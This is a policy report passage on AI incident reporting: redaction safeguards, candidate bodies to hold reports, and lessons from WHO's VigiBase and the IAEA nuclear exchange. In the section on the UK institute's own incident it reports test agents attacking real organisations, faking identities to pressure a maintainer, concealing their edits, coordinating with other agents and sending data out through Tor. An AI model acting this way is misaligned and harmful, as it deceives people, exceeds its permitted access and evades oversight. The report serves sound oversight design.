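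The simplest safeguard that defenders of restricted access can offer is to require a written reason for each redaction. California and New York already do this for published documents, but a clearinghouse could also make the developer label each redaction as a hazard, a trade secret or personal data, with no category for information that is merely embarrassing. An auditor could then check each label against the full text.

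If restrictions had an expiry date, anyone who wanted to keep a detail secret for longer would have to justify it. The clearinghouse could publish a withheld software flaw after 90 days unless an official renewed the restriction with a new reason. This would work less well for the biological answers in the invented report, which might be as dangerous in ten years as they are today. A compulsory review every year or two would be safer for such material than automatic publication.

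Independent reviewers could settle disputes over redactions. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a panel of outside experts to judge contested reports of AI flaws. Under that proposal, finders and companies would resolve most cases without the panel. A similar panel could rule on redactions if its members had permission to see the full report and no financial interest in the company. The panel would probably take weeks to decide, so the clearinghouse should send private warnings immediately and leave only the wording of the public entry to the panel.

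## Which government body should hold the data

How well redaction rules and promises of confidentiality work depends on the body that holds the full reports. Governments have so far chosen very different bodies. California chose an emergency office, New York chose a financial regulator, and the EU chose its AI Office, which also enforces the rules. A task force under the US director of national intelligence is working on a federal reporting process.

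### Six criteria

A good holder would have:

- the technical skill to read an agent's logs and tell a fault in the model from a fault in the test;
- independence from the companies that file reports, in money, staff and access;
- enough distance from enforcement that engineers and companies will be candid;
- legal power to demand a report, or the logs behind it, from a company that would rather not hand them over;
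- the ability to keep secrets from both spies and competitors;
- a duty to publish what it learns.

No existing AI body has all six, and some of them conflict. Bodies that can compel a company to report can usually punish it too, and those that are best at keeping secrets rarely publish much. The candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Holder | Technical skill | Independence | Distance from enforcement | Power to compel | Secrecy | Duty to publish |
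|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | High | Medium, since it needs companies' goodwill | High | None in the UK or US | Medium | None |
| Cyber agency | High on break-ins, lower on model behaviour | High | Medium | Some | High | Low |
| Intelligence or defence body | Mixed | High | Medium | Little | Very high | None |
| Sector regulator | High in its own field | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Varies |
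| Emergency-management office | Low | High | Medium | Through the attorney general | Medium | Yearly totals |
| Financial regulator | Low so far | High | Low | High | High | Yearly totals |
| Independent investigator | Not yet built | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Industry self-regulatory body | High | Low | Low, if it can fine members | Over members only | Uncertain | Depends on its charter |

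### AI safety institutes

The main argument for giving the data to an AI safety institute is its expertise. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tried to catch up. Governments have caught up most in their AI safety institutes. Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, concentrates the federal government's expertise on frontier AI. But it lacks the statutory authority and resources to do its job, and they want Congress to provide both, with at least $84 million a year.

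The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same weakness. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. The report lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

Parliament could fix that with a law. A harder problem is that an institute which tests dangerous models may cause an incident itself, as AISI did in July 2026.

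### The UK institute's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten test runs in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The runs were among 122 attempts at a challenge by seven models, which AISI ran to compare two cyber ranges, or simulated networks for testing hacking skills. The developers' misuse filters were switched off for the tests, and internet access was deliberately left open.

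In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused its accounts.

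This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. They told GitHub, found no evidence of real-world harm, and published an account a week later, on 4 August. OpenAI took much longer to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

AISI was therefore quick and open, but if it had also been Britain's clearinghouse, it would have sent the report, received it and judged how serious it was. In its account, AISI admits that some prompts wrongly led the agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge by the intended route, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also calls what the agents did "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That is generous, because general network monitoring caught the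 agents and nothing was monitoring the test itself as it ran.

Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. An outside investigator would probably have put that conclusion near the top of its report.

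AISI planned an independent review by METR but was still negotiating the scope when AISI published. Anthropic also contracted METR to review its own earlier incidents. That agreement has generous terms. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended only if both sides agree, and lets employees share confidential information. In both cases, however, the organisation under review chose its reviewer.

Running tests should not disqualify a body from holding incident reports. AISI's skill comes from its testing. In follow-up work published in October, AISI examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and drew broader lessons from it, which an emergency office would have struggled to do. A better remedy than disqualification is a rule that any report about AISI's own tests goes to someone else, who can read the logs without asking permission.

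In Britain the obvious substitute is the National Cyber Security Centre, but the centre could end up reviewing its own advice, which AISI is using to rebuild its test environments. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one of which will build the capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not name the body that will run it.

### Cyber and intelligence agencies

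Most of the serious cases of 2026 were break-ins, which is a good argument for giving the data to a cyber agency. CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, already takes reports of intrusions and sends out warnings, and the 2022 act on cyber incidents lets it subpoena companies in critical sectors that fail to report. But security staff tend to look for the vulnerability and fix it, as Services Australia's did after receiving OpenAI's email. A cyber agency can also do little when an agent files false visa applications through a public form, or when a chatbot harms someone.

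Intelligence agencies have secure buildings, cleared staff and knowledge of what hostile states are attempting. Rosen and Covino recommend making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the federal "fusion point" for AI risk information. They would leave industry reports to CAISI, which they think is better placed to handle them. That division makes sense, because a company whose AI agent has misbehaved is not a foreign threat, and its engineers may hesitate to tell a spy agency about it.

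The White House has leaned toward security agencies. Its June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA the lead on secure deployment of frontier models. In October Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to run the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of these bodies has a duty to tell the public about AI incidents. The British equivalent, the National Cyber Security Centre, is even more closed because it belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency that freedom-of-information law does not cover.

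### The proposal for a threat fusion centre

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposed an AI threat fusion centre, where government and AI company staff with security clearances would pool secret information. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction for the Pentagon. She wrote a month after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. The government and Anthropic had no shared set of facts and no established process for agreeing on one.

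Companies would send the centre suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and answers, and evidence of dangerous abilities, but not logs that identify users. Agencies would tell companies how hostile groups were trying to get weapons, so engineers could design safeguards against real threats. The centre would also test models using classified information. Hersman would start with biology, which has no established channel.

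Her best argument is that a formal recipient for incident reports, with clear rules, would reduce two legal risks. Export-control law can make it an offence to pass on information that would help someone build a weapon, so a company that finds such information in a model's answers may be safer saying nothing. Competitors who pool what they know also risk breaking antitrust law.

Hersman wants firewalls to keep the data from regulators and police. The centre would not collect foreign intelligence itself, and companies would help govern it. The firewalls should make reports more candid, but the companies' role would make the centre somewhat less independent. Few outsiders could check how well either arrangement worked, because so much of the material would be classified.

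The centre would make a poor general clearinghouse, and Hersman does not propose it as one. She wants to fill gaps, starting with a single subject. Her main concern is people who misuse models, but AI incidents can also happen without misuse, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Regulators and emergency offices

A sector regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration knows its field, can demand records and can order a dangerous product off the market. Those are good reasons to keep sending it reports of AI failures in that field. But some incidents, such as an AI agent getting into a wholesaler's price files, may not fall under any sector regulator.

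Financial regulators are well suited to keeping reports confidential. They routinely hold commercial secrets from dozens of competing banks and have long experience examining reluctant companies. They can also share confidential information with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential AI reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. This would be an easy way for California to get information held by New York. However, New York's new office still has to acquire the technical skill.

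An emergency-management office has staff on duty at night and phone numbers for every police force and hospital in the state. If an AI agent were shutting down a water system, these would matter more than knowledge of machine learning. They would matter much less in the following months, when someone would have to compare 40 reports and work out what they have in common.

### An investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board

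The board is the model for the independent agency that CSET wants. In 1974 Congress separated it entirely from the Department of Transportation, whose own agencies might be at fault in an accident. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. (This protects them only so far: President Trump dismissed a member in 2025, before his term was over.)

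An airline must notify the board immediately after an accident. Investigators secure the wreckage and flight recorders, and can subpoena records and witnesses. They invite organisations with useful knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to supply engineers who help establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers may not take part, and the board's staff do the analysis alone. The board publishes the evidence, votes on a probable cause and issues recommendations. It cannot force anyone to adopt them, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days.

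Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Courts apply this only to the conclusions, including the probable cause, and let plaintiffs use the investigators' factual reports. One reason for the rule is that the companies the board blames cannot cross-examine its experts, yet a jury would probably treat an official finding as conclusive. The rule also keeps the investigation useful, because a manufacturer would send lawyers instead of engineers if a finding could decide a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

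Under a similar rule, Hugging Face could have used the agents' transcripts in court, but not an official finding that OpenAI's handling of the June alert had caused the break-in. The company would have had to persuade a jury of that with its own experts.

This model also works well when government causes an incident. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so it can contribute to a crash. After a helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board examined the FAA's helicopter routes as well as the pilots' actions. Within six weeks, it urged the agency to close one of them. A British board with the same powers could have taken custody of AISI's logs on 28 July.

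Investigators depend on the companies they investigate for technical help, though in 2024 the National Transportation Safety Board cut off Boeing's access to information about an inquiry after Boeing discussed it with reporters. AI investigators would depend on developers even more, because the evidence is on the developers' computers, and they would need the power to stop developers from deleting it. A different body would also have to collect reports of near misses, as NASA does in aviation.

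### An industry self-regulatory organisation

Brokerage firms in the United States answer to FINRA, a private body that they fund. It writes rules, inspects its members and fines them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI, with a board of independent technical experts. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

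The Treasury secretary helped draft a government version that would report to the SEC, and the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea was still under consideration in October. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

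These plans are mainly about testing models, so the body would need an extra mandate to collect incident reports. It could do this well, because industry money could pay salaries that a government cannot, and engineers might talk more freely to former colleagues. American nuclear operators set up such an organisation in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and circulates lessons in confidence, and operators take it seriously because an accident at one plant would threaten them all. A federal regulator that can close plants backs it up.

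The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. FINRA reduces this conflict of interest by giving public members a majority on its board, though critics worry that those members drift toward the industry's view. A body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The article recommends keeping industry money out of writing the safety standards and having companies pay for shared testing equipment instead.

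*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (Steele, 2026) allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. A stock exchange has proposed a narrower version of self-regulation, described in Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Its rules would require an independent examination and a public report every year on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. They would presumably bind only companies that list there, and they concern policies more than incidents.

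### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Some of these disputes are about checkable facts. Supporters of a separate investigator believe that companies tell an enforcer less. From 2027, OpenAI may have to report the same event to Cal OES, New York's financial regulator and the EU's AI Office. An auditor with access to all three reports could see whether the company left more out of some than others. Other factual questions include whether government can hire enough skilled people and whether outsiders who read the logs will find AISI's account of its own incident accurate.

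Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Hersman wants to keep weapons out of the wrong hands, and a data holder that publishes nothing is acceptable for that purpose. The Commons committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risks are acceptable. That is difficult if Parliament cannot see the incidents. A safety board will give up some accountability to prevent future accidents, while a victim may reasonably care more about the accident that harmed them.

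### One holder or several

A single central holder can match reports with one another, gives a hacked company one place to report to, and avoids spreading a few dozen skilled analysts over six agencies. But one break-in could expose all the data, a government could more easily misuse it, and any conflict of interest at the holder would affect every report.

A federated system leaves reports with several agencies, which share them in a common form. Wei and Heim found that even the FAA, a single agency, runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, controllers, flight attendants, technicians and others. MedWatch, by contrast, is one system with different forms for different senders. Separate programmes let each group report to people who understand its work, but somebody has to compare the results, and in AI nobody yet has a duty to do so.

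A federated system with CAISI at the centre is probably the most sensible arrangement for the United States. Congress would have to give CAISI legal powers and a duty to publish. Classified reports about weapons would go to something like Hersman's centre, and a separate board would investigate the worst cases, including any that CAISI's own tests caused. Britain could do much the same with AISI. This system would cost more than a single office. Companies might also be unsure where to send a report, so CAISI should accept all reports and forward those that belong elsewhere.

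The agencies could match reports without copying all their files to one place. Each agency would send a central index a short entry with the date, the model and the type of failure. The agency would also put stolen credentials and account names through a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same credential always produces the same code, but nobody can recover a long, random credential from its code. An attacker could work out a website address by hashing every known address and comparing the codes, so the agencies would have to mix in a secret key that they all share.

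If Hugging Face had reported its stolen credentials to one agency on 16 July, and OpenAI had reported the credentials in its agents' files to another, the index would have shown identical codes. But the index finds only exact matches, so if two agencies described the same behaviour in different words, an analyst would still have to read both reports.

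## How the WHO pools drug safety reports in VigiBase

Drug safety already has a federated reporting system that covers nearly the whole world. National agencies collect reports of suspected side effects and send them to VigiBase, a database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden maintains for the World Health Organization (WHO). VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026).

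### From thalidomide to a global programme

The system began as a response to thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in 46 countries took for morning sickness. It caused severe limb malformations in an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 babies. In 1961 a doctor in Germany and another in Australia separately linked the drug to the malformations. Nobody was pooling such cases across borders at the time. Two years later WHO's member states passed a resolution asking governments to collect reports of serious drug reactions systematically, as Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* recounts.

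Ten countries started the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring as a pilot in 1968. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, the aim was to alert countries to patterns of harm that their own data might not show. If a drug harms one user in 100,000, a country with 200,000 users can expect two cases, and its doctors may report neither. Twenty such countries together can expect 40 cases.

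The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) has run the programme's operations since 1978, under an agreement between Sweden and WHO. It is an independent, self-funded foundation with about 200 staff, and it supports more than 180 member countries and regions. Its *How to understand data on side effects* describes UMC as the custodian of the data, not the owner, with no regulatory role. UMC can warn members about a drug, but only their own regulators can change its label or take it off the market. UMC is therefore further from enforcement than most of the bodies that might hold AI reports. It also cannot force drug companies to hand over information, and relies on national authorities to do so.

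Some members have a legal duty to contribute. EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* cites an EU regulation that requires the European Medicines Agency to make all reports of reactions in the EU promptly available to WHO. Other countries can leave, and the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026 (Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *The United States has officially left WHO*). Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports that VigiBase had in common only with the main US drug database, more than a quarter of VigiBase's total after they removed duplicates. The US government publishes much of that database, so UMC could probably keep copying the public part even without American cooperation. An international pool of AI incidents would be more vulnerable to a US withdrawal, because most frontier developers are American and their state filings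 are confidential.

Poorer countries contribute few reports. Excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines, 43.7 per cent of VigiBase reports with a known region come from the Americas and 1.6 per cent from WHO's African region. In May 2026 WHO's members acknowledged this imbalance in a non-binding resolution. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* says the members committed to modernising their national systems and adding ways for patients to report.

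### The path of a report

Suppose a woman in Eritrea develops a severe rash two weeks after starting an epilepsy drug. She or her doctor reports it to the national centre, perhaps through the phone app VigiMobile. WHO and UMC introduced the app in Eritrea at a workshop in October 2025, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*. The drug's manufacturer may also send a report if it hears about the rash.

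Staff at the national centre review the report, and some centres also judge how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. The centre then sends the report to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC). Members should send reports at least every quarter, according to UMC's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*.

All reports follow an international format called E2B, which has a separate field for each fact. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* lists the main fields: the country and type of reporter, the patient's age and sex, when the reaction began and how it ended, and the dates and purpose of each drug. The reporter also marks each drug as "suspected", "interacting" or "concomitant", which means the patient was merely taking it at the time.

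Two coded vocabularies make the reports comparable. WHODrug links brand names to their active ingredients and groups the ingredients into classes, so an analyst can count reports about one drug or a whole class. MedDRA does the same for reactions, with five levels. A report of "feeling queasy" gets a code under "nausea", which belongs to successively broader groups that end in "gastrointestinal disorders". Coders still have to use judgement, and *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* examined how their choices can distort later analysis of one group of lung diseases.

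VigiBase may count a patient twice if a doctor and the drug's manufacturer both report the same reaction. Panajotovikj and Mestres searched for pairs of reports that agreed on details such as the drug, the reaction, the time it took to appear and the patient's age, sex and region. They allowed one missing entry or one mistyped character in some fields. Removing the duplicates they found cut the total from 42.4 million reports to 39.5 million. This kind of matching would catch duplicates that an index of hashed credentials would miss, but it can also merge reports about different patients with similar details.

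### Who can see the data

| Reader | What they can see | What UMC withholds |
|---|---|---|
| National centres in the programme | All the data | Nothing |
| Licensed users, such as drug companies and academics | Individual cases, updated four times a year | Narratives, medical histories, laboratory tests, exact ages and countries |
| The public, through the VigiAccess website | How often people have reported each reaction to a substance, with totals by continent and age group | All individual cases |

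The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) vets licensed users first and charges them an annual fee that covers costs, according to its *VigiBase Extract Case Level*. UMC cites data-protection laws and its agreements with members as reasons for not publishing more. It also worries that people will misread raw numbers. For example, VigiAccess might show 5,000 reports of headaches for one painkiller and 500 for another only because the first has ten times as many users. UMC's *VigiAccess API* states that nobody can use the site to compare the safety of different products.

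Anyone who uses VigiBase data must accept a formal warning, the *Caveat Document* (2018) from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC). It explains that most reports are only suspicions, that the reaction may come from the patient's illness or another medicine, and that publicity can affect how many reports a drug receives. VigiBase has no figures on how many people took each drug. Anyone who publishes results must state that the likelihood of a link between the drug and the reaction varies between cases, and that the findings are not the opinion of UMC or WHO. UMC can refuse further data to anyone who leaves this out.

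An AI clearinghouse could easily attach a similar warning to its figures. VigiBase's access rules would suit AI less well. Narratives are withheld to protect patients, but the narrative of an AI incident often contains the lesson, such as how an agent escaped from a test.

### How analysts find a signal

A signal is a pattern worth investigating because it suggests a drug may cause a reaction. VigiBase doesn't record how many people take each drug, so analysts cannot calculate how often a drug harms people. Instead, they check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug.

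They first calculate E, the number of reports they would expect to mention both the drug and the reaction if the two were unrelated:

E = (reports on the drug × reports on the reaction) / all reports

They then compare E with O, the number of reports that do mention both, using a measure called the information component (IC). *Drug-associated hyperammonaemia*, a VigiBase study of drugs linked to high levels of ammonia in the blood, gives the formula:

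IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, an IC of 1 means roughly twice as many, and an IC of 2 means roughly four times as many. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts prevents false alarms from tiny numbers. If analysts expected 0.001 reports and received one, the raw ratio would be 1,000, but the formula reduces it to about 3.

If 20,000 of a database's 40 million reports mention a drug, 80,000 mention a reaction and 120 mention both, the expected number mentioning both (E) is 20,000 × 80,000 / 40 million, or 40. The information component (IC) is log₂(120.5 / 40.5), or about 1.57, so the pair appears about three times as often as expected.

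An AI database might hold 60 reports, of which 12 concern one developer, 15 concern one type of failure and six concern both. E is then 12 × 15 / 60, or 3, and the IC is log₂(6.5 / 3.5), or about 0.89. This looks like a weaker version of the same pattern, with twice as many reports as expected.

But six reports could easily have been four or eight by chance. Analysts therefore calculate a lower limit for the IC, the bottom of a range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, and they treat the pair as a signal only if that limit is above zero. Niklas Norén and colleagues published a simple approximation in 2013:

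Lower limit = IC − 3.3 / (O + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (O + 0.5)^1.5

| | Drug example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reports (E) | 40 | 3 |
| Observed reports (O) | 120 | 6 |
| IC | 1.57 | 0.89 |
| Lower limit | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| Signal? | Yes | No |

*Analysis of hemorrhagic transformation and intracerebral hemorrhage under combination therapy with alteplase* applied an older and longer formula to Japanese data. That formula leads to the same conclusions here, with lower limits of 1.30 and −0.67. If the AI database had three times as many reports in the same proportions, both formulas would give a signal.

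Less cautious tests would already flag the AI example. Panajotovikj and Mestres use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares a reaction's share of one drug's reports with its share of the reports for all other drugs. In the AI example, the failure accounts for 50 per cent of the developer's reports and about 19 per cent of everyone else's. The ratio is 2.7 and its lower limit is 1.2, just above the threshold of 1, and the six reports exceed their minimum of five. An AI clearinghouse would have good reason to prefer the stricter measure. With five developers and ten types of failure, it would have 50 pairs to test, and a test that wrongly flagged one pair in 40 would usually produce at least one false alarm.

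### A real signal from cancer treatment

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that remove some of the brakes on the immune system, which may then attack healthy tissue. *Neurologic toxicity associated with immune checkpoint inhibitors* used VigiBase to find which nerve disorders people reported unusually often with these drugs. One was myasthenia gravis, in which the immune system disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. It appeared in 0.47 per cent of reports about the drugs, compared with 0.04 per cent of all reports. The lower limit of the IC was 3.31, which corresponds to about ten times as many reports as expected.

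Doctors had already reported the link in individual published cases. Pooling many cases also let the researchers see that the disorder typically began about a month after treatment started and that around a fifth of the reported cases were fatal. Doctors can use the timing to decide when to look for muscle weakness. Companies might similarly learn from an AI equivalent that a certain failure usually appears several hours into an agent's task. A single developer may not have enough cases to establish that pattern.

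### How many reactions go unreported

Most side effects never reach any database. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. For serious reactions, the figure was about 85 per cent. Boehm (2014), in *OpenVigil Cave-at document*, cites a range of between one reaction in ten and one in 100 being reported.

Signal detection can still work when many reports are missing, as long as every kind of report is missing at about the same rate. If people had sent only a tenth as many reports of every kind in the drug example, O would be 12 and E would be 4. The lower limit would fall to 0.50, which is still high enough to count as a signal.

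Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches* warns that people may under-report the same reaction more for one drug than for another. Suppose the drug in the example did not cause the reaction and 40 reports mentioned both, as expected. If a television programme then made patients three times as likely to report that reaction to that drug, the count would rise to 120 and produce the same signal as before. An analyst would have to read the cases, check their dates and look for other evidence to tell whether the drug or the programme had raised the count.

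Better forms may not lead to more reports. Mikael Hoffmann, a Swedish physician, argues in Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice* that efforts to increase reporting fail because they do not help doctors care for the patient in front of them. He would rather make it easier to document reactions in the electronic records doctors already keep. AI developers could similarly add a field for suspected incidents to the software their engineers use to track faults, since engineers already have to record faults there to get them fixed.

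### What carries over to AI

The common format is the easiest part of VigiBase to copy. A form for AI incidents could borrow the three labels for drugs, for example by marking the model as suspected, a browser tool as interacting and the customer's software as concomitant. Investigators often need weeks to find out which part of a system failed, and these labels would let them record a suspicion without claiming to know the cause.

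But a patient can usually read a drug's name on the packet, while a hacked company may not know which model was behind the attack, as Hugging Face did not at first. Reports without a model name couldn't be used to calculate the IC, even though they may describe the most serious attacks. The method is better suited to products whose users know what they are using, such as chatbots.

Drugs also stay the same for decades, so reports from 1995 and 2025 can concern the same molecule. An AI developer may replace a model within months, or change its safeguards and tools while keeping its name. The 12 reports about one developer in the example might cover four versions of its model, with three reports each. The best remedy is probably a dictionary of AI systems with several levels, like WHODrug's, from developer to model family to exact version. Analysts could start at whichever level had enough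 reports, but they would have to check that they were not combining a fault the developer had already fixed with a new one.

VigiBase works without knowing how many people take each drug, so an AI clearinghouse could do without user numbers too. Developers that run models on their own computers can count how often people use them, and a clearinghouse that obtained those counts could calculate failure rates, which VigiBase cannot do. Probably nobody has these counts for downloadable models.

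Having so few developers is a more serious problem. Each drug accounts for a tiny part of VigiBase, so the rest of the database is a fair baseline. If a single AI developer filed 50 of the 60 reports, analysts would expect it to account for 12.5 of the 15 reports of a given failure. Even if all 15 were its own, the IC would be only 0.25. If every developer's agents had the same flaw, no developer would stand out.

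The IC would be fairer to careful companies than a simple count of incidents. A developer that searched all its logs and reported twice as many incidents of every kind would also have a higher expected count for each kind. But a company that searched for one particular problem, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test logs for break-ins, could look unusually prone to that problem.

A clearinghouse would do better to have experts read every report of a rare, serious failure, such as a break-in by an AI agent, than to calculate ratios. It would also need to work much faster than VigiBase, whose members may send their reports only once a quarter. The attack on Hugging Face came only about six weeks after the first warning sign.

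## How nuclear incident reports are shared through the IAEA

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear power plant in Ohio. It was meant to release steam when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose too high, then close. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded that a relay was missing from the valve's control circuit. Cooling water kept escaping, but a gauge made it look as if the system was filling up, so the operators turned off the emergency pumps adding water. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a second valve on the same pipe. The reactor had been at only 9 per cent of full power, and the fuel was not damaged.

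The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began almost exactly as the one at Davis-Besse had, according to *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014), by the Davis-Besse shift supervisor. Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors, but the one at Three Mile Island was running at nearly full power. It shut down eight seconds after a pump failed, and its fuel still gave off as much heat as a 55-megawatt reactor, according to the National Academies' *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, the operators again cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Nobody died, but *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) puts the cost at $973 million.

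Davis-Besse's owner told the NRC about the stuck valve in September 1977 and filed a written report in October. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might turn off the pumps too early and damage a reactor's core. The company had not sent new instructions to Three Mile Island when operators there made that mistake. The regulator and the manufacturer both had the facts, so more reports would not have helped unless somebody had also worked out the lesson and told the other plants.

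### The international reporting system

In 1978, a committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an OECD agency, approved an international exchange of incident reports. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made the plan more urgent, according to the NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015), and a trial began in 1980. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant* then asked member countries to take part, with the NEA "serving as a clearing house". In 1983, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear agency, opened the exchange to all its members with nuclear power programmes.

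The two agencies still run it jointly, as the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). In 2022, 37 countries participated, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. The IAEA has separate systems for research reactors and for plants that make or process nuclear fuel.

Each country appoints a national coordinator, who decides which events are of international interest and submits reports on them. Taking part is voluntary, but NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) notes that a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, supports it. Article 19 of the convention obliges countries to take appropriate steps to collect and analyse operating experience, act on it, and share what is important, but it doesn't set a minimum number of reports.

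In Britain the coordinators work for the nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's *The Role of the UK National Coordinators* (2021) advises them to search ONR's incident database and meet regularly with plant operators to choose which events to report. The operators have written most of the reports, since they know the most about what happened. A British plant needs a licence to run, and the licence requires arrangements for reporting incidents, which ONR expects to include the IAEA's systems. An operator could therefore get into trouble with ONR for not taking part, even though participation is voluntary for the British government.

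### What a report contains and who reads it

The OECD's original guidelines gave eight grounds for reporting an event. They include radiation above legal limits, damage to safety systems and serious design faults, but also near misses and series of incidents that would each be unimportant alone. ONR tells its coordinators that the best test is whether an event has taught people something new. OpenAI's message board would have met this criterion in May 2026. ONR's test is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident.

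A full report contains a narrative of the event, its direct and root causes, an assessment of what it meant for safety, the corrective actions and the lessons learned. The British template also covers which safety barriers failed and which one stopped the event. Readers can search the database by codes for details such as the failed component and the type of error.

Under the original guidelines, countries had one month to send a short report and normally three months to send a detailed one. The secretariat passed reports on within three working days. Countries can still send a preliminary report within a month if the information is urgent.

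By 2020 the database held more than 4,300 reports and was receiving about 80 more each year. Annual reports peaked at 231 in 1985, and the yearly average fell from 169 in 1981 to 1990 to 83 in 2009 to 2018. NEA and IAEA warn that a rise or fall in reports does not show whether plants have become more or less safe. Coordinators may have become more selective about which events they report.

Only authorised users, including regulators, power companies, manufacturers and researchers, can read the reports. These users get an email when a new report appears and may not share the report with outsiders. The agencies say they restrict access because people disclose more when the public can't read the reports.

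The public gets a summary that covers about three years at a time. It does not compare countries or types of reactor, and a plant's neighbours could not use it to find out how safe that plant is. The volume for 2015 to 2017 came out in 2020 and drew on 246 reports, 62 per cent of which involved human performance. It describes six events in detail and gives general lessons from the rest, such as the need to supervise contractors more closely.

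Coordinators also meet every year. In autumn 2025 they heard more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025). National regulators then decide what to do with the information. At the NRC, a unit called the Clearinghouse does the kind of review that nobody did properly for the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. It puts foreign reports through the same process as American ones. Its staff pick out events that might matter to US plants, have specialists study them, and recommend a response, from an email to an order that plants must obey.

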